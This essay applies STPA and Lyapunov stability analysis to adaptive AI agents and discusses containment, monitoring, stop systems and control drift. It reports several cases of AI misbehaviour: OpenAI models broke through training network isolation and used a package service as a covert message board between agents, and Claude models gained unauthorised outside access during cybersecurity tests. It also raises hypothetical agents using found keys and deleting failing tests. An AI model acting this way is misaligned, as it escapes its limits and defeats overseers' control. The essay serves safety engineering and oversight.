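In one of Eslami and Yu's simulations, an agent at Level 3 switches between two controllers, one for each of two goals. If the agent stays with one controller, a disturbance shrinks in the long run, by about 7% per step under the first and 6% under the second. But if the agent alternates between them at every step, the disturbance grows by about 2% every two steps. When the agent keeps each controller for eight steps, the system settles.

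A controller that eventually removes a disturbance may let it grow at first. An agent that switches between two such controllers too soon can keep interrupting them before the disturbance starts to shrink. In STPA's terms, switching too early is an unsafe control action even though both controllers are sound, so an analyst who examined each one separately would miss it.

### The stability condition

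Engineers can use a Lyapunov function to prove that a fixed loop settles. The function measures how far the system is from where it should be. If its value always falls at some minimum rate, the system has to settle, much as a swinging pendulum comes to rest when friction reduces its energy.

In a loop that changes, each configuration can have its own Lyapunov function. A switch may therefore raise the number, because the new function can give a higher value to the same state. The jump factor is the most by which a switch can multiply it. Eslami and Yu suggest limits on how fast an agent adapts, minimum times between switches, and analyses that allow for delays, but they give no formula that combines them. The usual reasoning about switched systems in control theory leads to one. The decline must outweigh the jumps and everything else that works against it. If engineers can express each of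 the other effects as a loss from the decay rate, the condition is:

λ > a + g + d + ln(μₛ)/Tₛ + ln(μᵣ)/Tᵣ

- λ is the decay rate, the slowest rate at which the Lyapunov function falls in any configuration when nothing else interferes.
- a is the most that the agent's adaptation of its parameters can take away from this rate.
- g is the same for changes of goal.
- d is the same for delays, for example while the agent reasons or waits for a tool.
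- μₛ is the jump factor for switching controllers, and Tₛ is the average time between such switches.
- μᵣ is the jump factor for reconfiguring the workflow, and Tᵣ is the average time between reconfigurations.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The logarithms convert separate jumps into a steady rate that engineers can compare directly with the decay rate. In *t* seconds the agent reconfigures its workflow about *t*/Tᵣ times, and each reconfiguration can multiply the Lyapunov function by μᵣ. Together, these jumps have the same effect as continuous growth at a rate of ln(μᵣ)/Tᵣ per second.

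Suppose, using invented numbers, that the decay rate is 0.5 per second, the jump factor for reconfiguration is 2, and all the other terms add up to 0.3. That leaves 0.2 per second to absorb the reconfigurations. To meet the condition, they must be more than ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 seconds, apart on average. If the agent starts to reason for longer and the other terms rise to 0.4, the minimum average interval becomes about 6.9 seconds. An agent that reconfigures every five seconds would then no longer meet the condition. If the other terms reach 0.5, no interval is long enough to meet it.

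The two controllers that failed together make a more realistic example. With suitable Lyapunov functions, Eslami and Yu's equations give a decay rate of about 0.13 per step and a jump factor of about 1.46, and none of the other terms applies. Switches must therefore be more than ln(1.46)/0.13, or about 2.9, steps apart on average. This agrees with the simulation, in which the system settled with eight steps between switches but not with one.

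The same equations show that the system would still settle with only two steps between switches, although that interval breaks the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some stable loops fail it. Any loop that passes should be stable, provided that the constants are true bounds. A company that only estimated the constants would need a generous margin.

### What engineers must know before deployment

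To rely on this condition, engineers must fix the set of possible configurations before deployment. They also need a Lyapunov function for each configuration, a limit on the jump at each switch the agent can make between them, and limits on how fast parameters and goals can change.

The number of jumps grows quickly with the number of tool combinations the broker can grant. With its five fixed bundles, engineers have to examine 20 possible switches, counting each direction separately. If it could grant any combination of 20 tools, there would be about a trillion switches. A single jump factor could cover all of them, but somebody would have to prove that it did.

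Making the agent switch less often does not replace these proofs. In another of Eslami and Yu's simulations, a Level 4 agent alternates between a simple controller and a longer pipeline with internal memory. The disturbance grew much more when the agent kept each configuration for eight steps than when it switched at every step, the opposite of what happened with the two controllers. Waiting longer between switches helps only if each configuration settles when left alone.

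The failure in their Level 2 example also involves more than speed, although Eslami and Yu attribute it to speed. An agent adjusts a gain, which determines how strongly a controller pulls a weight on a spring back to its resting point. The weight comes to rest when the agent adapts slowly, but its movement grows when the agent adapts 20 times as fast. The adaptation rule can only lower the gain, and once the gain falls below −1, the controller pushes the weight outwards harder than the spring pulls it back. The fast agent's gain fell below −1, and the equations show that the movement cannot grow without limit unless this happens. A lower limit on the gain would therefore have prevented the failure at either speed.

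Engineers do not always have to list the configurations one by one. At Level 5, Eslami and Yu describe an agent that invents new goals by choosing how heavily to penalise errors and effort. If the process follows known linear equations, a standard calculation turns any suitable choice into a controller and, under the usual technical conditions, yields a Lyapunov function that proves the loop stable. This works even for a combination that nobody had thought of. The set of configurations is infinite but still known, because this method covers every member.

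### Why language models rarely qualify

No comparable method exists for a new tool used by a language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys attempts to put language models into control loops. Much of the older theory still applies. Engineers can treat the model's thinking time as a delay and a failed request as a lost message, after which the previous settings stay in effect. They can treat a wrong answer as a disturbance, like a gust of wind against an aircraft. If the disturbance has a known limit and the rest of the loop can tolerate it, the process stays close to its target.

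Nobody can reliably supply that limit for language models. The same prompt can produce different answers, and nothing guarantees that a small change in the input will produce only a small change in the output. The models can also be confident when they are wrong, so engineers can't infer the error rate from the probabilities a model assigns to its words. Mathematical verification methods for neural networks do not scale to networks this large. Du and Chan found almost no Lyapunov analyses of loops that contain a language model, and they report that stability across switches triggered by the model remains largely unanalysed.

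In their preferred design, the language model is a slow supervisor that adjusts the settings of a fast controller engineers have already certified, and a filter checks each adjustment. This would suit the water heater, but a coding agent usually has no certified controller beneath it, because its commands act directly on files and services.

It is unclear which number should fall. In a repair task, the count of failing tests would be an unreliable Lyapunov function because the agent could lower it by deleting the tests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a drift score instead. By default, 60% of the score depends on how many rules the agent breaks, and 40% on how far its recent mix of actions differs from that of a well-behaved session. The framework tolerates a minor violation if the agent recovers within a set number of steps, but this does not prove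 that the score will keep falling. An agent that used the backup key through ordinary commands and broke no listed rule might hardly change its score.

Randomness alone can also lead a language model to produce plans that engineers have not examined. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) calls this "generative drift" and notes that there is still no quantitative theorem on how well an agent's guarantees survive such changes.

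### A stable system can still be dangerous

Even a complete proof of stability would not show that a system is safe, which is STPA's main concern. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) distinguishes stability, which means driving a system to a point or a set, from safety, which means never leaving a safe set. An agent that went back to copying customer records every night, however often somebody interrupted it, would be stable but unsafe.

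A system can also do harm before it reaches a good state. The stability condition limits only the average time between reconfigurations, so it allows occasional bursts. Three quick reconfigurations with a jump factor of 2 could raise the Lyapunov function eightfold before it falls again. If the function grows with the square of the temperature error, the error in a water heater could nearly triple, and the water could scald someone before it settled at the right temperature. If the system leaks records during a burst, settling later does not undo the leak.

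Engineers can prove safety and stability together by fitting a Lyapunov function to the safe region. In *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (2025), the function equals 1 at the edge of that region. If its value starts below 1 and only falls, the system can never reach the edge.

If every configuration keeps the system inside the same safe region, the system stays there however often the agent switches among them. But such a region may not exist. For example, rapidly alternating between Eslami and Yu's two controllers can eventually drive the system out of any bounded region around its target.

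### Changes inside and outside a known family

For STPA, the useful distinction is whether a change stays within a known family of configurations. A family is known if engineers can describe its members in advance and certify each one, individually or by a general method. The simplest cases are systems of Diemert and Weber's Types I and II, which choose from fixed lists.

When the family of possible configurations is known, STPA and stability analysis can support each other. An analyst can use STPA to examine whether the broker could change the agent's bundle of tools too early, and the stability condition could supply the minimum average time between changes. In the illustration above, the safety constraint would be that changes must average more than 3.5 seconds apart. This is better than an engineer's guess when the process is physical and has good equations. The broker could still restrict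 a coding agent to five configurations, but nobody yet knows how to obtain the decay rate or the jump factors for such an agent.

If the agent adopts a configuration outside the family, the stability condition cannot be used to predict whether the loop will fail, because nobody has established any of its constants for that configuration.

Some coding agents are designed to add to their own tools. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that considers after each step whether to build itself a new tool. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes a missing function, tests it in a sandbox and then adds it permanently. Such a test can show that the function does its job, but not how it will interact with the system's other capabilities. In *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026), agents keep their new tools from one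 task to the next, so the configuration that engineers examined at the start may soon be out of date.

Learning theory has a similar result. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider an agent that can change how it learns. A standard guarantee holds that, with enough data, a learner will do nearly as well as the best predictor available to it. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the complexity of the whole family of predictors the agent can reach stays below a fixed limit. In their example, an agent fits curves to data and allows itself a more complicated curve whenever that improves its score. Without a cap, the family of curves can become too complex for the amount of data, even though each step looks like an improvement.

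They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on fresh data by a set margin and keeps the family under the cap. The proof assumes that the data come from an unchanging source, which may not be true for an agent working in a company. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training, where a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations if an agent can expand without limit what it is able to learn.

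Restricting the family of configurations available to an agent can also rule out a specific change, which limiting how often it reconfigures itself cannot. An agent that reconfigures itself once a year would satisfy almost any required average interval between changes, but that one change could be to start using the backup key.

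## Keeping the real system within the analysed structure

A defender of STPA can accept that nobody will list every key an agent might find, because the analysis is still valid if something restricts the agent to the channels in the diagram. Its conclusions about the coding agent would then hold for the same reason as conclusions about a brake controller, which is that the real system stays within the structure the analysts examined.

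A company can try to meet this condition by enforcing the structure through limits on the agent's tools, permissions and network access. It can also watch for departures from the diagram and respond to them, or allow changes to the structure and repeat the analysis after each one.

### Tool limits derived from STPA

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to derive rules that a program can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though every tool has worked properly and nobody has attacked the system.

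The analysts ask what each affected person values and turn those values into losses. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value prompt notice of changes. This leads to two rules:

- An email must leave out private details that its recipient is not entitled to see, unless the user approves their release.
- After every change to an event, the agent must email each attendee.

Doshi and colleagues use a shortened STPA that goes from losses to requirements without a control structure or a table of unsafe control actions. Asking the usual STPA questions about "send an email" would have led to both rules, since the agent can send an email that reveals too much or fail to send one that people need.

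A program outside the agent would then check each tool call before it takes effect. It could block the call, allow it, ask the user, or require a further call. To decide, it would need information on what each tool can do, which data are confidential and which outputs are trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues want tools to supply this information as labels through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

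Alloy, a program that searches for counterexamples, quickly found leaks in a model of this design without the rules. When the rules were added, it found none in any sequence of steps up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result depends on correct labels and a given list of tools, and the program that would check real calls was still being planned.

The rules can also interfere with each other. One cautious option in the paper is to block all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But an agent that has to list events to find a conflict could then never email anyone about the change.

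Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. The coding agent is much closer to general-purpose. Its tool for running commands can read, write, delete and connect to other computers, so a label for that tool would reveal very little about what any particular command does.

*Soteria* (2026), another system for enforcing rules while an agent runs, makes the dependence on a list of tools explicit. It describes an agent's work as a sequence of tool calls:

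σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩, with every aᵢ in T

Here *a* is a tool, *x* its inputs, *r* its result and T the set of tools. The work conforms if the sequence satisfies every specification and each call meets its tool's precondition. The sequence does not include actions taken through channels outside T, so the agent's work could conform even if customer records left the company through one of them. A separate mechanism has to close those channels.

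### Training without the internet

OpenAI closes many of them during training by removing the internet connection. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the current measures. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, a sandbox limits what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and barriers at the network and cloud boundary cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models constantly try to break out.

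A model in training still needs software and data, however, so some channels have to stay open. In the July incident that reached Hugging Face, one of these was an internal service that supplied software packages. The models used it to reach the internet, and they wrote files to it that served as a message board between agents that were meant to be isolated from each other. A diagram that showed the service only as a source of packages would have missed both uses. Enforcement therefore has to limit which channels an agent has and what it can do with each one.

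According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), OpenAI accepts that even several layers of isolation cannot be guaranteed to contain a more capable model, so it keeps testing the barriers.

### Who controls the filter?

A network filter is itself a controller. Its control action is to block a request, and its process model is the list of permitted addresses. It can let a forbidden request through, block an alert that the operator needs, act after the data have left, or stop filtering when a temporary rule expires. The company could add a monitor to catch these errors, but the monitor and anything that checks it can also fail, so adding controllers in this way never finishes the analysis.

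To end this regress, the last controller must have a fixed structure, be analysable by ordinary means, and be beyond the agent's command or influence. It doesn't have to be perfect. A missing cable is a good example because it has no settings for an agent to edit. A short program on a separate computer may be nearly as good if its only input from the agent is the requests it checks. Engineers can analyse such a program much as they would a brake controller.

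They still have to show that the agent cannot reach the mechanism, which is again a claim about the real structure. However, this claim is narrower than "no channel outside the list", because it concerns one small mechanism rather than everything the agent might ever find. If a test shows that the agent can reach the mechanism, they can also move it further away.

It helps if a failure of the mechanism itself stops the agent. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI's central stop system, Control Room, does this. When monitoring finds a dangerous job, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. The software also refuses all requests if someone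 switches Control Room off or tampers with it, so an agent that disabled Control Room would stop itself.

This protects against a broken stop system, but not against a slow response like the one in September or against programs the model has already started elsewhere.

The bigger difficulty is that OpenAI can isolate a model only while it doesn't need to do ordinary work. 日本時事新聞 describes how the protections change at each stage:

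| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In employees' everyday work, outside the isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | With individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions. During internal use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. It monitors all of the model's output at this stage and generally requires employees who use its coding agent to turn on an automatic review of risky operations.

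The coding agent in the running example is at the internal stage. Alignment may make the agent less likely to use a key it finds, but the key still works. So the claim that the real system stays within the diagram depends partly on the agent's good behaviour, which is much harder to establish than the absence of a cable. A company can restore some of the isolation by keeping the filter's settings and the stop system out of the codebase the agent works on.

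### Comparing the system with its diagram

If a company cannot prevent every change, it can look for changes by comparing the channels that exist with those in the diagram. These changes include added channels, such as the backup key, and lost ones, such as the air traffic controller's disabled alert at Überlingen. An automatic check could compare the agent's permissions, running programs and network connections with the diagram every minute.

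This would find many new actuators and sensors, but only those that leave a trace in the company's records. It would not find the agent's influence over controllers. For example, when a reviewer comes to trust the agent's summaries, neither the reviewer's permissions nor the agent's change.

Detection also has to be fast enough to prevent the harm. If the halt took 35 seconds, the maximum in Control Room, the operator's loop in the late-stop example would take 125 seconds instead of 100. The sandbox would have to hold outgoing transfers for more than 125 seconds, so detection still relies on enforcement to delay the harm.

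Too many false alarms can make the check useless. Suppose a company's agents open 10,000 new connections a day, of which one is dangerous, and the check wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People would have to examine about 100 false alarms to find the real one. At ten minutes each, that is almost 17 hours of work a day. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many notifications get used to them and stop paying attention.

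A check that looks only for changes can miss a diagram that was wrong from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Comparing each day's network with the previous day's would have found nothing. A better check would try to open a public website from inside the test environment before each run and cancel the run if the site loads.

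Anthropic reported in July that it had found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found no other cases as serious as these four. Reviewing the selected transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so a company has little choice but to use AI for a search this large. Because the January breach was not found until August, the search could only help prevent later breaches.

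Outside evaluators have also questioned how much such monitoring can detect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher, and examples withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

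The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, safety currently depends more on the models' inability to exploit gaps in the structure than on the company's ability to close them, and a more capable model would reduce that protection even if the diagram stayed the same.

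### Repeating the analysis

A company that wants its agents to gain new tools has to repeat the analysis each time they gain one. Human analysts are too slow to do this often. In a pilot at Google that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months. An agent that changed its tools every ten minutes would make over 21,000 changes in that time.

The comparison is a little unfair because a repeat analysis can reuse most of the earlier work. But in the coding example, an analyst would still need nearly an hour to answer the 52 questions about one new control action, and the agent would have changed its tools five more times in that time.

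Language models can carry out STPA much faster than human analysts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, describes a tool that divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. For each control action, the program then creates four blank entries, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

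Five models used the tool to analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for a drone. They found an average of 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, depending on the model. The study's experiments cost only tens of dollars in total.

Each control action can have at most four entries, so the model with the longest tables must have listed at least 46 control actions per system on average, while the model with the shortest could have listed as few as 12. The models probably drew quite different control structures. The program guarantees that the table covers the control structure as drawn, but that structure is still the least certain part of the analysis.

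When a model's answers were cut short in eight entries, the tool recorded those entries as "not applicable" and logged the fallback. This is worrying because "not applicable" in an STPA table means the action can't be unsafe in that way. A safer default would be to mark such entries as unanswered and block approval of the analysis until somebody fills them in.

The study also applied the tool to a description of the tool itself. The analysis identified dangers such as an unlogged call to the model, a change of model between runs, and a system description altered to steer the results. The last danger is especially relevant if an agent describes its own new tool to the program that decides whether that tool is safe.

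The researchers used such dangers to derive eight rules for governing the tool. A pair of strong models rediscovered all eight when they analysed the tool's description, but a weaker pair found only three. A company that chose a weak model because it seemed more trustworthy might therefore get a worse analysis. The researchers put the rules into ordinary code as well as into the model's instructions. For example, the program won't send out a report that contains errors unless an engineer gives a written reason. This ends the regress in checks that the model can't bypass by persuasion, although they cover only the faults their designers anticipated.

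No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison, so this study, like the earlier ones, doesn't show how many important hazards the models missed.

People would still need time to review the results. If an agent requests six tools an hour and a reviewer can review one, the queue grows by five an hour. The company must keep each tool switched off until its review is done, or the agent will use it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Repeat analysis therefore works when an agent asks for a tool, but not when it finds an access key and uses it at once.

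### Changes that the company approves

The two remaining FRAM patterns in the study by Carlucci and colleagues describe how the company's own staff can undermine these measures while following every procedure.

The first pattern, "correlated control drift", arises because one set of policies governs the developers, the agent, code review and monitoring. Over some months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each decision seems reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster pushes them all toward weaker controls.

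Suppose four safeguards each independently miss one harmful change in ten, so that one in 10,000 gets past all four. If one safeguard declines until it misses two in ten, twice as many harmful changes get through, and if all four do, sixteen times as many get through. A team responsible for only one safeguard would see a small decline and might reasonably accept it.

To reveal this drift, a check has to compare the current permissions with those on which the STPA was based. Comparing them with the approved permissions would not reveal it, because the company has approved every exception. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the volume of agents' code relative to the reviewers' capacity. These would work well as leading indicators if someone had the authority to halt further exceptions when a figure passed its limit.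 Carlucci and colleagues would publish only summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since details of the gaps could help an attacker.

In the other pattern, "model swap discontinuity", the company replaces the agent's model overnight but keeps monitoring that was calibrated to the old model and may not detect the new one's mistakes. No controller, control action or feedback channel has changed, so comparing the system with the diagram would not reveal a problem. The analysis could still be out of date, for instance if the new model can do harm in ten seconds when the old one needed five minutes.

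A company at least knows when it replaces a model, so it can require a new analysis, test the monitors on the new model, and give that model the old one's permissions only after the tests are complete.
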